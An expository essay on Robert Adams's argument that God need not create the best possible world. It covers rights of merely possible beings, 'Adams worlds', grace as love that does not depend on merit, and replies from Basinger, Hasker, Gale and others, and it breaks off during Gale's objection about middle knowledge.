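# Robert Adams's argument that creating less than the best wrongs no one

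## The question Adams asked and the view he opposed

Philosophers of religion have long asked whether a perfectly good God, able to make any world he liked, would have to make the best one. Many philosophers and theologians have thought so. In *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), Robert Merrihew Adams argued that they were mistaken, at least by the standards of Jewish and Christian ethics. Adams thought God could be perfectly good and still make a world of creatures whose lives are good, knowing that he could have made a better world with other creatures in it. He thought the creatures God made would have no grievance, and that God's choice could come from grace, a love that does not depend on how much its object deserves it.

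### Possible worlds and proposition (P)

A possible world, as philosophers use the phrase, is a complete way things could have been, including everything that would ever exist and everything that would ever happen. The world we live in is one possible world. Another is exactly like it except that you skipped breakfast this morning, and in a third the dinosaurs never died out and no human being ever lived. So whoever chooses a world to create also chooses who will ever exist, and most of Adams's argument depends on that fact.

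Ranking possible worlds means judging which is better as a whole. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Divine Freedom*, William Rowe compares a world of nothing but dead matter swirling in a void with one that has conscious creatures whose lives are meaningful, morally good and happy. Almost anyone will rank the second higher. Rowe counts both moral goods, such as the exercise of virtue, and non-moral ones, such as happiness, towards a world's value. Adams describes worlds as more or less "excellent" and gives no formula for excellence. Rowe, following G. E. Moore, points out that the best whole may have some parts that are not the best. A top-ranked world could therefore contain some creatures less admirable than others God might have made.

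Adams set out to reject a claim about such a ranking. The claim, which he labelled (P), is that a perfectly good moral agent who makes a world at all must make "the very best world that he could create". A moral agent is someone who acts and whose actions we can judge morally. (P) does not require the agent to create a world, only to create the best one he can if he creates any. The best world that a being of limited power could create might be quite modest, but an omnipotent God has no such limit, so the best he could create is the best of all possible worlds. Anyone who accepts (P) and believes that an omnipotent and perfectly good God made this world has to conclude that no better world was possible.

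That is a hard conclusion to defend in a world with plague and war, and this difficulty explains much of the interest in (P). If (P) is true, a critic of religion needs to find only one way the world as a whole could have been better. Adams says explicitly that the believer must still hold that the world is good if (P) is false, but the believer no longer has to hold that no better world was possible.

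The question also bears on God's freedom. If God is necessarily perfectly good, and perfect goodness requires making the best world, then it seems he could not have made any other. Rowe concludes that it would then make no sense to thank God for making this one. Denying (P) seems to avoid this conclusion, though Rowe does not think Adams's way of denying it succeeds.

### Why (P) attracts people

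The simplest reason to accept (P) is that God, being all-powerful and all-knowing, has none of the usual excuses for doing less good than he could. A person can often be excused because doing more would have demanded too much of her, because she was tired, or because she did not know something. But if God knows of a better world and could make it as easily as a worse one, it is hard to see what would stop him.

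Plato thought that only a fault in the creator could lead him to make something less good than he was able to. In the *Timaeus*, his dialogue on the making of the cosmos, he identified that fault as envy and argued that a good creator, having no envy, makes the world as good as he can. Adams treats this as the classic statement of the view that a lesser world would reveal a flaw in its creator's character.

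Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher most closely associated with (P), wrote in his *Theodicy* of 1710 that a being who does less good than it could is "lacking in wisdom or in goodness". Because he held that God lacks neither, he accepted that ours is the best of all possible worlds.

(P) also follows from act utilitarianism, which, as Adams uses the term, is the view that each of us has a moral obligation to bring about the best state of affairs we can. A whole world is the largest state of affairs there is. A perfectly good agent meets every obligation, so a perfectly good agent who could make the best world would make it. The theory also implies more than (P), because it says a creator must make the best world if that world is better than nothing at all.

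Adams thinks it is no coincidence that Leibniz, the best-known defender of (P), had an ethics of this kind. Adams reads him as holding that human beings, who cannot foresee most of the consequences of their actions, ought to follow generally beneficial rules, while God, who foresees everything, must aim directly at the best result in each case. On this reading, (P) comes from applying one account of goodness to a being with unlimited knowledge. Anyone who rejects that account needs another reason to believe (P).

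### What Adams assumed and what he claimed

Adams set narrow limits to his own argument, and several later disputes about it turn on them.

Adams assumed for the sake of argument that there is a best possible world, though he did not believe it. He saw no good reason to deny that for every possible world there is a better one, just as for every number there is a larger one. In that case God could not create a best world, and Adams thought it would be unreasonable to think less of God for not doing so. Leibniz had held that if there were no best world, God would have created nothing. Adams replied that having no created world is itself a less excellent state of affairs than many worlds God could have made. Rowe mentions two further possibilities, that several worlds are tied for best and that some worlds cannot be compared with one another. By granting that there is a single best world, Adams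 accepted the assumption most favourable to his opponents. If his argument succeeds on that assumption, (P) fails even when the creator has a definite best option.

His second assumption, unlike the first, favours his own side. He assumed without argument that the right standards of moral goodness are not utilitarian, because defending that claim would have made the paper too large. He knew that the paper therefore gives a convinced act utilitarian no reason to change her mind. He thought utilitarian views were not typical of the Judeo-Christian ethical tradition, though he acknowledged that Leibniz was far from the only Christian to hold them.

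Adams accordingly claimed only that one can reject (P) consistently with Judeo-Christian religious ethics. He did not claim to have shown that (P) is false on every ethical view, that God exists, or that God in fact chose a lesser world. A reader outside that tradition will probably give the two halves of his case unequal weight. The half about grace openly relies on a religious ideal of character. The half about whether a lesser world must wrong anyone relies mostly on claims about rights, benefits and personal identity that a secular reader may also accept.

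Adams did not offer a complete theodicy, an account of why a good and all-powerful God might permit evil. He said in a footnote that his argument was obviously relevant to the problem of evil, but that he did not claim to have solved it. The argument would not be enough to solve it, because showing that a good God may make a world less excellent than the best does not show that he may make one containing the particular horrors of this one.

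### The paper among Adams's later works

Adams was a Presbyterian pastor on Long Island for three years before he trained as a philosopher, and he published the paper in *The Philosophical Review* at the end of four years of teaching at the University of Michigan. Adams (2009) recalls in *A Philosophical Autobiography* that he began writing about love, divine and human, in the following academic year, partly because of his work on the problem of evil. He planned a book about love and drafted several chapters, but decided that they did not form a book. Much of that work eventually went into *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), his large book on ethics, which gives the idea of excellence priority over the idea of obligation.

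Adams also extended the 1972 paper's argument to questions about evil and our identity. In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979), he argued that none of us would have existed without a great many past evils, and that God has therefore not wronged us by permitting them if our lives are worth living on the whole. He went beyond the earlier argument by adding that God could be perfectly good and still permit evils that are necessary for ends he loves, even if those ends are not the best he could obtain. The two papers are chapters four and five of his collection *The Virtue of Faith and Other Essays in Philosophical Theology* (1987).

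By then he had lowered his hopes for the second line. He had expected the point about identity to provide a framework for a theodicy, but while on leave in 1979 and 1980 he concluded that it would not solve enough of the problem. Adams (2006) returned to the point in *Love and the Problem of Evil*, where he set aside whether God was justified and asked how we should feel about evils to which we and the people we love owe our existence. He answered with a form of ambivalence: we regret the evils and still, on the whole, welcome the lives that depended on them.

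### Two charges against the creator of a lesser world

Having set aside utilitarian standards, Adams could see only two kinds of reason for believing (P). The first is that a creator who knowingly made a less excellent world would necessarily wrong someone, or be less kind to someone than a perfectly good agent must be. The second is that his choice would necessarily show a defect of character, even if he wronged nobody and was unkind to nobody. Plato's appeal to envy is of this second kind. Adams answers the first by describing a lesser world in which no creature could reasonably complain of having been made, and the second by appealing to grace.

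This way of putting the matter depends on the distinction between wronging someone and acting wrongly, which ordinary speech tends to blur. You wrong someone when you violate that person's claim or right. If you break a promise to a friend, you wrong the friend, and she can complain on her own behalf. Acting wrongly is a broader category, because an action can be wrong, and the agent can be right to feel guilty about it, even if he violated no individual's rights.

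Adams's clearest example comes from the 1979 paper. If we keep squandering the earth's fuel and leave no oil or coal for the people of 2140, they may think we treated them unfairly. But an energy policy affects where people live and work, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so within a few decades practically everyone born is someone who would not have been born under a different policy. If the people of 2140 have lives worth living, it is hard to say that our waste injured them, since they would never have existed had we conserved. Adams does not conclude that we may waste what we like, and he says that such a consequence would discredit his argument. Waste could be unfair even to future individuals if it made it more likely that some of them would have lives so miserable that one would wish, for their sake, that they had never existed. For Adams, though, the chief reason to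 conserve is that we ought to care about the kind of society our actions will lead to, and that reason does not depend on anyone being wronged.

Adams had drawn the same distinction, between doing wrong and wronging someone, in a more painful case in 1972. A couple take a drug before conception so that their child will have a severe intellectual disability, and then raise the child with devotion. Adams agrees that they have done wrong but denies that they have wronged the child, who is happy on the whole and, he supposes, could not have existed without the disability. The parents may rightly feel guilty, and he suggests that because their guilt then focuses on the child, it is easy to mistake doing wrong for wronging the child.

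Given this distinction, the two charges may not cover every way a creator could act wrongly. Perhaps a creator could make a lesser world without wronging any creature or showing any flaw of character, yet still act wrongly because he had a duty to make something better. Adams excluded the utilitarian version of this view at the start, but non-utilitarians can also hold that it is wrong to knowingly create a being less excellent than one could have created instead. Adams discusses this principle, which he labels (Q), late in the paper. He accepts that it would entail (P), but rejects it because it condemns choices that most people find innocent.

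The charge of wronging someone is easier to test because it requires a victim. Adams assumes that nothing exists except God and what God has created, so anyone God wronged by creating a lesser world must be one of his creatures.

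## Why a less than best world need wrong no creature

Adams answers the charge of wronging someone by looking for a victim among God's creatures and arguing that there need not be one. His reasoning runs like this:

1. Anyone God wrongs by making a lesser world is one of his creatures.
2. Nobody can wrong a being that never exists.
3. So the victim, if there is one, lives in the lesser world that God makes.
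4. God could make a lesser world in which every creature has a life worth living and no creature would have been happier in any other world where it could have existed.
5. No creature in that world would have gained anything if God had made a different one.
6. God does not wrong a creature by choosing one world over another if the other would not have benefited it.
7. So God could make a world that is less than the best without wronging anyone.

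Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others. Few people would dispute step 1 when the creator is God, so an opponent has to challenge step 2, 4 or 6.

### Beings God never creates

Adams argues that God does not wrong the people who would have had wonderful lives in the best world, and is not even unkind to them, because there are no such people, although they may seem to have the most to lose from God's choice. On his view, only actual beings have rights, and we can have obligations only to actual beings. A merely possible being is one who could have existed but never does. God therefore has no obligation to any such being to bring it into existence.

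Adams's argument is compatible with the duties most of us think we have to future generations, who do not exist yet and may never exist. He takes talk of such duties to mean that there is some chance that future people will exist and that, if they do, we will have wronged them by acting in certain ways. Suppose a company buries leaking drums of poison under a field. If a family moves there in a hundred years and falls ill, the company has wronged that family, although none of them was alive when it buried the drums. If nobody ever lives near the field, the company was reckless but has no victim. On this account, we can owe future people clean soil if they come to exist, but we cannot owe it to them to make sure that they exist.

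On this account, creating a miserable creature leaves a being who can complain, while declining to create a happy one does not. We might still think it a pity, or even wrong, to decline.

### The world Adams describes

That leaves the inhabitants of the lesser world. Adams thinks it fairly plausible that God could make a lesser world with three characteristics:

- None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.
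- No creature in it is so miserable, taking its life as a whole, that it would have been better off never existing.
- No creature in it would have had a happier life overall in another world where it could have existed.

We can call the last of these the happiness condition. Grover (2003), in *This world, 'Adams worlds', and the best of all possible worlds*, uses "Adams world" for any world that meets the happiness condition and contains no creature whose life is so miserable that it would have been better off never existing.

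No creature in an Adams world has a complaint, because none would have been better off if God had made a different world. A creature that also exists in the other world is no happier there, and one that does not exist there gains nothing by not existing, because its actual life is not worse than nothing. This holds whether or not the creature would have existed in the best world, so Grover can leave that characteristic, which matters only when the happiness condition fails, out of his definition.

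Even if a different choice would not have benefited a creature, it does not quite follow that the creature had no right to it. If you promise me something useless, for example, I may have a right to it although it does me no good. Adams admits in a footnote that there may be rights of this kind, but he sees no plausible reason to think that a right not to be created is one of them. Nobody has made the creature a promise, and it is hard to think of anything else that could give it such a right.

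Grover accepts this part of the argument, although he thinks it does little to explain why God permits evil and holds that a creator who wrongs no one might still be less than perfect. He also points out that the conditions for being an Adams world are easy to meet. Every lifeless world meets them, since it contains no creature that could be miserable or could have been happier elsewhere. An Adams world may therefore be very dull, because the term means only that no creature in it has a grievance of this kind.

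Some theories of identity imply that every world meets the happiness condition. Leibniz, the best-known defender of (P), thought that each possible individual exists in only one possible world. As Adams (1979) points out, any difference in events makes a different world, so on Leibniz's view none of us could have existed if anything had gone differently. Grover concludes from this that every world meets the condition. On Leibniz's view, then, no creature could complain that God should have put it in a happier world. Few philosophers now accept that view, but Adams's 1972 argument does not depend on it, because he needs only one lesser world that meets the condition.

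The requirement about misery is harder to relax. Grover thinks that someone whose life is on the whole a burden to him has a complaint, even if he could not have existed with a better life and even if God could not have spared him without doing greater harm to others.

### When every lesser world leaves someone less happy than they could have been

Adams expects any doubts about his lesser world to concern the happiness condition. He therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that no world short of the best meets it, and asks whether God must then wrong someone by making a lesser world. An example with four possible worlds illustrates his answer.

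| World | Who exists, and how happy they are |
|---|---|
| Best | Ann 100, Bo 100 |
| W | Cy 60, Di 60 |
| V | Cy 70, Di 40 |
| U | Cy 40, Di 70 |

The numbers measure happiness over a whole life, and any life above zero is worth living. For simplicity, this example treats the world with the higher total as better, although Adams does not equate excellence with happiness. None of the three lesser worlds meets the happiness condition. Cy would be happier in V than in W or U, and Di would be happier in U than in W or V.

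Suppose God makes W. Cy has 60 and could have had 70, and he might complain in either of two ways.

Cy might simply say that God ought to have made V because he would have been happier there. But Di has 40 in V instead of 60, so Cy is asking God to favour him at her expense. Di could make the same plea for U at Cy's expense, and God could not satisfy them both. Adams calls this kind of complaint a claim to special treatment, and he thinks it is unreasonable and no evidence that God has violated anyone's rights.

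Cy might do better to appeal to a general principle that does not favour him in particular, namely that God should never create a world containing a creature who would have been happier in another world God could have made. A God who followed this principle would reject W and U because Cy would be happier in V, and would reject V because Di would be happier in U. The only inhabited world left is the best one, where Ann and Bo live and Cy does not. (The principle would also let God make a lifeless world, but Cy would not be there either.) So if God had followed the principle, Cy would never have existed. Adams concludes that Cy could not possibly have benefited from God's following it, and that God has not wronged him by ignoring it.

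It matters here that the creatures of the lesser world would not exist in the best one. If Cy also lived in the best world, with 100, he could reasonably say that the principle would have greatly benefited him.

Later in the paper, discussing the couple who deliberately conceive an impaired child, Adams gives a simpler test for a single creature. A creator does not wrong a creature by creating it if the creature's life is not so miserable that it would be better off never having existed, and if nobody who came into existence in better or happier circumstances would have been that same individual. Cy does not pass this test, because he would have been happier in V. But Adams claims only that passing the test is sufficient for not being wronged, so Cy's failure to pass it does not show that God has wronged him.

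### When the gain would cost nobody anything

Now add a fifth world, X, in which Cy and Di both have 70. X is still worse than the best world, with a total of 140 against 200, and its inhabitants do not exist in the best world. If God makes W when he could have made X, neither of Adams's answers works. Cy is no longer asking for a favour at Di's expense, since Di would gain too. He can also appeal to the general principle, because a God who followed it could have made X. Such a God might have made the best world instead, in which case Cy would not have existed, but the principle could have helped him.

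It does not follow immediately that God has wronged him. That would require the further, substantial claim that a creature has a right to any happiness its creator could have given it without making anyone worse off. But God's choice of W would need some other defence. This does not support (P), because God could make X, an Adams world that is less than the best. Neither Cy nor Di would have any complaint about living in X.

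W would face a similar objection even if no lesser world met the happiness condition. Suppose we replace X with two worlds, one where Cy has 70 and Di 60, and another where Cy has 60 and Di 70. Neither is an Adams world, because in each of them one person would have been happier in the other. Yet Cy can still ask why God made W when he could have had ten more while Di kept her 60. Adams describes the plea for special treatment as one that would leave some other creature less happy than God could have made it. Cy's request would leave Di less happy than God could have made her, but no less happy than she is in W, so it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable. The defence is secure only for a lesser world in which nobody could have been happier without someone else there being less happy.

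A complaint about fairness, which Adams does not discuss, could be a problem for his argument even in such a world. If God makes V, one of the original four worlds, Cy has 70 and Di has 40. Di might say that God should have treated them more equally. She is not asking God to favour her over Cy, because W would give them 60 each. A God who cared about equality between them would still have created her, since she exists in W. Adams's two answers therefore do not meet her complaint. He can give up V, however, because he needs only one lesser world that wrongs nobody, and W still qualifies.

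### Happiness with no upper limit

There may be no happiest life that Cy could have. If so, for every world with Cy in it, God could make another in which Cy is happier, and no world that contains him meets the happiness condition. If Di always loses when Cy gains, the answer to the plea for special treatment still works. The case is harder if God can make everyone happier without limit and without any loss, with happiness at 60 each, then 70, then 80, and so on. Every world in the series then stands to the next as W stood to X.

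When the series stopped at X, God could have made a world that left Cy with nothing to complain about, but with no upper limit, Cy could make the same complaint at a thousand or a million. A God who treated that complaint as decisive would never create Cy at all, and Cy would lose a life worth living. Adams's answer to the appeal to principle therefore applies again. It also becomes hard to maintain that there is a best world. If Ann and Bo could be happier without limit too, and if their happiness always adds to the excellence of the world, then no world is the best and no creator could satisfy (P).

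Cy might accept that God had to stop somewhere but still ask why God stopped at 60. The philosopher David Basinger argues that even if no human life is the happiest possible, we can describe an ideal one, with everything we think makes life worth living. It might include good health, fulfilment, harmony with nature and freedom from pointless suffering. He compares this with the common Christian belief that people in heaven have the best kind of existence, which allows that they could be even happier. God could give Cy an ideal life in this sense, so Cy would not be asking for the impossible.

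It is a further question whether God owes Cy an ideal life, but if he does, he could meet that obligation in a less than best world by giving every creature there an ideal life. A duty to treat one's creatures well does not determine which creatures to create, so it does not establish (P).

Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, discusses a human version of the problem, in which a genie offers you any level of welfare and there is no highest level. Chris Tucker thinks that you may rationally choose a level even though a higher one was available. Kraay replies that some philosophers think no choice is permissible in such a case, and that a choice good enough for a human being may not be good enough for God, who is supposed to be unsurpassable in goodness and rationality. Kraay's second point is a reason to doubt that God is perfect, but it does not give Cy a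 grievance.

### Kindness and rights

People can be unkind without violating anyone's rights. Vitale (2020) gives two examples in *Non-Identity Theodicy*. If you walk past a beggar without acknowledging him, you may not have violated his rights, but you have not acted lovingly. If a boy cuts open mice for fun, we can conclude that he does not love the mice, whether or not he has moral obligations to them. In the same way, a God who respected everyone's rights might still have failed to love some of his creatures as he should.

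In an Adams world God could not have made any creature happier, so he has not been unkind in this way. Whether he has been is a question for a world like W, where Cy has 60 and could have had 70. Adams says this question is too complicated to discuss adequately in the paper, and he makes only three remarks about it.

First, people who believe God made the best world may face the same question. The best world, like a lesser one, may contain people who could have been happier. If God could also have made a world with Ann's happiness at 120 and Bo's at 10, Ann is less happy in the best world than she might have been. Grover doubts that she could reasonably object, since she would be asking for a worse world overall so that she could be happier.

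Adams thinks kindness to a person is at least closely related to a tendency to promote that person's happiness, and he concedes that the two may be the same. If they are, God is less than perfectly kind to anyone he could have made even somewhat happier.

Finally, Adams argues that God can be perfectly good and very kind to all creatures even if his kindness to some is limited in this way. God may have given everyone a very satisfying life, although some would have been slightly happier in another world. A perfectly good agent may also have strong reasons for doing less for someone than he could. People have held that God might leave a person less happy as a punishment, to avoid interfering with someone else's freedom, or for the sake of the best possible world. Adams suggests that God might also want to create and love every member of a certain group, and be unable to create them all without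 leaving some less happy than they might have been.

W fits that description if X is unavailable, because God wants both Cy and Di to exist and cannot give them 70 each. If X is available, God can create both at 70, so wanting both no longer explains why he made W. The word "slightly" also matters, because Adams does not say how much happiness a creature could lose before the reason stopped being good enough.

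Adams thinks wanting these particular creatures is as legitimate a reason for limiting kindness as wanting the best possible world. A defender of (P) will probably object that making the best world serves the good of the whole, while wanting particular creatures looks like a mere preference. Adams says his suggestion fits the religious ideal of grace. His answer about kindness therefore depends on that ideal more than his answer about rights does.

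### Basinger's objection and Hasker's reply

Basinger objected that God might wrong people even if Adams is right about identity and their lives are worth living (*In what sense must God be omnibenevolent?*, *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, 1983). He later restated the objection. According to Kraay, Basinger thinks the objection applies even to a world with all three of the characteristics Adams describes.

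In his restatement, Basinger imagines a man, Jones, whose son would be very happy as a doctor. Jones wants him in the family business, where his life would be satisfying but less so, and Jones has enough influence to get his way. Basinger thinks that Jones wrongs his son if he uses that influence mainly for his own benefit. His principle is that you should not knowingly make someone in your power less happy solely or primarily to satisfy your own desires. Whether you wrong the person depends on why you act, however good their life turns out to be. Basinger thinks Jews and Christians in particular should accept this principle, citing the command to love your neighbour as yourself.

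Basinger discusses the case of Helen Keller, the American writer whom a fever left blind and deaf at nineteen months. Adams had argued in his 1979 paper that she had no good reason to wish, for her own sake, that the fever had never happened, because the good life she cared about was built around its effects. Basinger replies that if God let the healthy infant fall ill primarily to satisfy his own desires, he wronged her then, and her later happiness does not change that.

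But Jones's son and the infant Keller both existed before anyone decided how their lives would go, and Basinger supposes that each could have been happier. Nobody in an Adams world is in that position. No creature there could have been happier in any other world, so God cannot have made it less happy than it would otherwise have been. The examples are therefore stronger objections to what Adams said about Keller than to his central argument of 1972. They would also count against a God who made W instead of X because W pleased him more, since he would be treating Cy and Di much as Jones treats his son.

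The implications of Basinger's principle are less clear when X is unavailable and God makes W because he wants to create and love both Cy and Di. That desire is God's own, as Jones's wish for help in the business is his own. But God leaves Cy with 60 because V would have left Di with only 40, and Jones has no comparable reason.

Basinger also points out that Adams's defence requires God to know in advance whose lives will be worth living. For people with free will, this would take middle knowledge, which includes knowledge of what each person would freely choose in any possible situation. Many religious thinkers deny that God has it, and Basinger notes that Adams is one of them. Without it, God could not normally be sure that every life in the world he was making would be worth living, unless he intended to guarantee a good afterlife to anyone who needed one. This restricts who can use the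 defence, but it does not show that anyone in an Adams world has a complaint.

The philosopher of religion William Hasker (1984) replied to the original paper in *Must God do his best?*, which took up Basinger's wider view that God must do all he can, within the legitimate constraints of the world, to give each person the best possible quality of life. On Basinger's account, Hasker granted that this view was coherent and had some initial plausibility, but thought natural evil made it untenable. Keller's fever was very unlikely to have been the direct result of a free choice that God had to respect. God could also have left her with only a slight hearing impairment without anyone noticing the intervention. Anyone who thinks God must do his best for everyone has to insist that God had some reason not to intervene, without being able to say what it was. Hasker preferred to give up the requirement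 and accept that God permits a great deal of pointless suffering while pursuing his overall plan.

Basinger (1985) answered Hasker in *In what sense must God do his best*. In the later restatement, Basinger argues that Hasker confused two ways in which a good can outweigh an evil. Sometimes the evil produces the good, as when suffering builds character. Sometimes the good comes first and makes the evil possible. A world where people can choose freely and grow morally might be worth having even though it allows some suffering that benefits nobody. Someone who thinks God must do his best for everyone can appeal to goods of the second kind, and so need not find a benefit in Keller's fever. Basinger admits that such a person cannot always explain why God did not intervene in a particular case. But he thinks Hasker's alternative is worse, because it asks people to worship a being who seems to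 have weaker obligations than some human parents do.

Hasker and Basinger were arguing about what God owes to people who already exist. Even if Basinger is right that God must do everything he can for each of them, God could do that in the kind of less than best world Adams describes. Basinger does not claim to have refuted Adams. He thinks believers ought to accept his principle about selfish motives, but he grants that nothing compels them to, and that those who believe in middle knowledge can side with Adams.

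## Grace and love that does not track merit

A creator who has not wronged or been unkind to anyone might still have a bad character. Someone who lets his beautiful garden die because he cannot bear to think of anyone enjoying it may violate no one's rights, but we think less of him. Adams accepts that a perfectly good agent must be generous, noble, high-minded and free from envy, as well as kind and respectful of rights. But people disagree about what the moral ideal includes, and Adams thinks that Jews and Christians include a virtue he calls grace, which Plato did not.

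### Two definitions of grace

Adams defines grace as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. A gracious person does not worry about whether the people he loves are worthy of his love. Adams then suggests it may be better to say that a gracious person sees what is valuable in someone and does not worry about whether it is more or less valuable than what he could have found in someone else.

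The revised definition requires love to take notice of what its object is like, whereas the original might suggest a love that does not. Suppose a woman takes in a stray dog. She likes that he is good-natured and that he tilts his head when she talks. She has never asked whether the shelter across town has a cleverer dog, and she would not swap if it did.

She was not looking for a stupid dog, either, and her love for hers would be no less gracious if he turned out to be the cleverest in the county. Likewise, Adams says that grace in creation is not "a preference for imperfection as such". God could have been gracious in creating the best possible creatures, as long as he did not choose them because they were the best. Adams adds that nothing in a gracious God's character would require him to choose creatures for that reason.

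Vitale points out that God may also have made far more excellent beings, in other parts of our universe or in other universes. God's making us therefore does not show that he passed over better creatures, and someone who believes that God loves us graciously can leave open how we compare with the rest of creation.

If grace is a virtue, Adams has an answer to Plato. A gracious creator might make creatures less excellent than others he could have made, simply because he wanted to create and love them, and this choice would not reveal any fault in him.

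### The evidence from worship

In his 1972 paper, Adams argues that Jews and Christians regard grace as a virtue, though he does not try to prove that it is one. His main evidence is how they worship. They thank God for their existence as "an undeserved personal favor" and do not normally praise him for his good judgment in creating them. Religious writers often play down the worth of human beings considered apart from God's love, and wonder why God should bother with them. Adams quotes Psalm 8, in which the psalmist looks at the moon and the stars and asks what man is, that God should be mindful of him.

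Adams thinks these attitudes fit badly with the idea that God created us because he had to in order to bring about the best state of affairs. If God made you because the best world includes you, he would have had that reason even if he had no particular interest in you.

The psalmist's humility is weaker evidence than the worshipper's gratitude. A believer in (P) can be just as humble, because he may think of himself as a minor part of the best possible world and be amazed to have a place in it. The psalmist also says that God made man little less than God and put all things under his feet, which does not suggest that human beings are a poor choice. The believer in (P) has more difficulty regarding his existence as a personal favour, but he can still thank God for loving him, even if he does not think that God chose him out of love.

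Adams describes the typical religious attitude as gladness that oneself and others exist, gratitude to God, and an admission that there could doubtless be more excellent creatures. He says this attitude need not be complacent, because the life one accepts gladly may include a struggle against certain evils. He concludes that when people with this attitude call God perfectly good, they are not committed to saying that God would create only the best world.

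All this supports Adams's limited claim about Judeo-Christian ethics, but it gives someone outside the tradition little reason to admire grace.

### Love and comparison

Adams's later work offers such a reason, because it starts from love in general. In passages from *Finite and Infinite Goods* quoted by Vitale, who builds a theodicy on Adams's ideas, Adams denies that always preferring what is best is "an inescapable part of the ethical ideal". He also says that anything we would recognise as a paradigm of love includes some interest in a relationship with the beloved for its own sake. If a man wants his friend's company only because the friend is useful to him, we doubt that he loves the friend.

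Adams also thinks that comparison gets in the way of appreciation, which he regards as essential to love. He admits that this sounds odd, since we sometimes feel most appreciated when someone ranks us above others. But suppose your husband told you that he had scored forty women before proposing and that you had come first. You might be flattered, but you would not have learned that he loved you, and you might wonder what would happen if he met someone who scored higher. Adams's point is that even being ranked first is quite different from being loved for oneself.

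Vitale applies this to his own marriage. He says he married his wife because he loves her and their relationship for their own sakes, and that he would have to question whether his love was genuine if he were unwilling to accept any loss of overall value for the sake of that relationship. People who love each other sometimes prefer being worse off together to being better off apart, and Vitale thinks this preference can be perfectly rational. He reads "for better or for worse" in the marriage vows this way.

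Vitale uses these examples to answer the worry that a God who knowingly chooses a lesser world is irrational, like a borrower who wastes money on a mortgage considerably worse than the best on offer. He replies that we do not value people as we value mortgages, and that someone who loves particular individuals has reasons that do not come from maximising value in general. He allows that government officials should perhaps not make decisions out of love for individuals, but he thinks that God is not in the position of an official.

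Favouritism in an official is objectionable largely because other people have claims on her. If she gives hospital beds to the patients she is fond of, she wrongs the patients she turns away. God also decides who will receive an enormous benefit, that of existing. But according to the first half of Adams's argument, he turns nobody away when he creates one group of people rather than another, because the others never exist and have no claims. If that is right, he can favour some possible creatures without being unfair to the rest.

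Adams's 2006 essay on love and evil also helps distinguish grace from settling for second best. To love a person, he writes, is to care about their particular projects and aspirations, and to find something in their actions and experiences that one wants to preserve. Adams says we cannot love what we regard as the best of a bad bargain, because "making do is not love". If God created Cy and Di, who live in the lesser world W, while wishing that he had Ann and Bo, who live in the best one, he would be making do. A gracious God would be glad of Cy and Di.

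These examples support Adams's claim about love better than his claim about creation. In each, the lover already knows the beloved, and whether God could love anyone in this way before creating them is a separate difficulty. We are also less suspicious of comparison before a commitment is made. We do not think worse of a man's marriage because he compared the women he met while looking for a wife, provided that he stopped comparing. A defender of (P) could say that God's choice of a world belongs to this earlier stage.

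### Loving better creatures just as graciously

It seems that God would have been equally gracious in creating superior beings. The philosopher Rick Repetti raises a similar objection about us. He argues that if we are souls who could have had different bodies, God could have created us as better beings in a better world, and could have shown grace without accepting imperfection. His version assumes that the same people could have had such different lives. But the objection can be made without that assumption, because the superior beings could be different individuals.

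Adams says that God could have been gracious in choosing the best possible creatures, so he can accept, without weakening his argument, that superior beings would have received just as much grace. The objection would be decisive against anyone who thought that God needed inferior creatures in order to show grace, which Adams does not. He appealed to grace to answer the charge that only a defect of character could explain the choice of a lesser world. That answer requires only that a gracious creator might choose a lesser world, even if he might equally have chosen a better one.

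The objection still challenges Adams. If God could have been gracious either way, why did he not create the better beings and love them graciously too? His generosity might seem to favour doing so, and his grace gives him no reason not to. *God and Possible Worlds*, a survey by Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, reports that Basinger thought the appeal to grace "perverse" and no answer to the charge of a defective character, while Hasker defended it. It also mentions Erik Wielenberg's objection that a God who made less than the best would lack a different virtue, pursuing good things in proportion to their value.

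### Whether grace requires a record of wrongdoing

Christians often use the word "grace" for the favour God shows to sinners, and Gale (1998), in *R. M. Adams's Theodicy of Grace*, argued that Adams's appeal to grace faces problems if we take the word in that sense. Gale thinks grace might well be a good answer to why God made people who are less beautiful, athletic or intelligent than others he could have made, but he objects to using it to explain moral evil. God could then excuse himself for creating people who behave worse than others he might have created by saying that he was being gracious to them. Gale is not certain that Adams meant to go so far, but thinks the idea worth testing.

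Gale begins by asking who receives this grace. Before creation there is nobody to choose from, so God is not like a football coach who picks a player from the bench without caring how hard he has trained. The recipients also cannot be merely possible people, because Gale treats a possible person as a set of properties, and a set cannot deserve or benefit from anything. The recipients must therefore be the real people God creates. But when God creates them, they have not yet done anything good or bad, so it seems too early to call them undeserving.

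God might still be gracious in advance to the people he creates if he knew what they were going to do. Gale takes an example from Donald Turner, in which parents leave out cookies for their children to eat after school, knowing that the children will misbehave at school. The parents can be gracious in advance because they foresee the misbehaviour. Likewise, Gale argues, God can give grace to future sinners in creating them only if he has middle knowledge, and so knows how each possible person would freely act.

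Gale then argues that the appeal to grace fails whether or not God has middle knowledge. If God lacks it, he cannot know that the people he is creating will turn out to be undeserving. Adams faces this problem because he denies that God has such knowledge. In *Middle Knowledge*, a comment on a paper by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, Adams (1973) doubted whether claims about what people would freely do "can be true at all". Gale cites a longer argument that Adams published in 1977.

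Gale thinks that if God has middle knowledge, nobody God creates is free. He compares God to someone who finds a machine with a button that starts a random process, such as the spin of a wheel of fortune, which may fire a gun at an innocent person. If you press the button by accident, you are not to blame for a death. But if you somehow know that the gun would fire, and press the button in order to kill, you have caused the death even though the process was random. Gale thinks that a God with middle knowledge causes what his creatures do in much the same way. In that case they do not act freely, so they cannot be morally undeserving, and God could not show anyone this kind of grace.

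On this side of the dilemma, Gale also argues that God would have to know what he was going to decide before he decided it. To choose Jones as an undeserving recipient, God must know that Jones will do wrong, but Jones will do wrong only if God decides to create him. Gale reports a reply from the philosopher Alexander Pruss that he calls "potentially devastating". Pruss argues that God needs to know only that Jones would do wrong if God created him, and that God can know this before making any decision.

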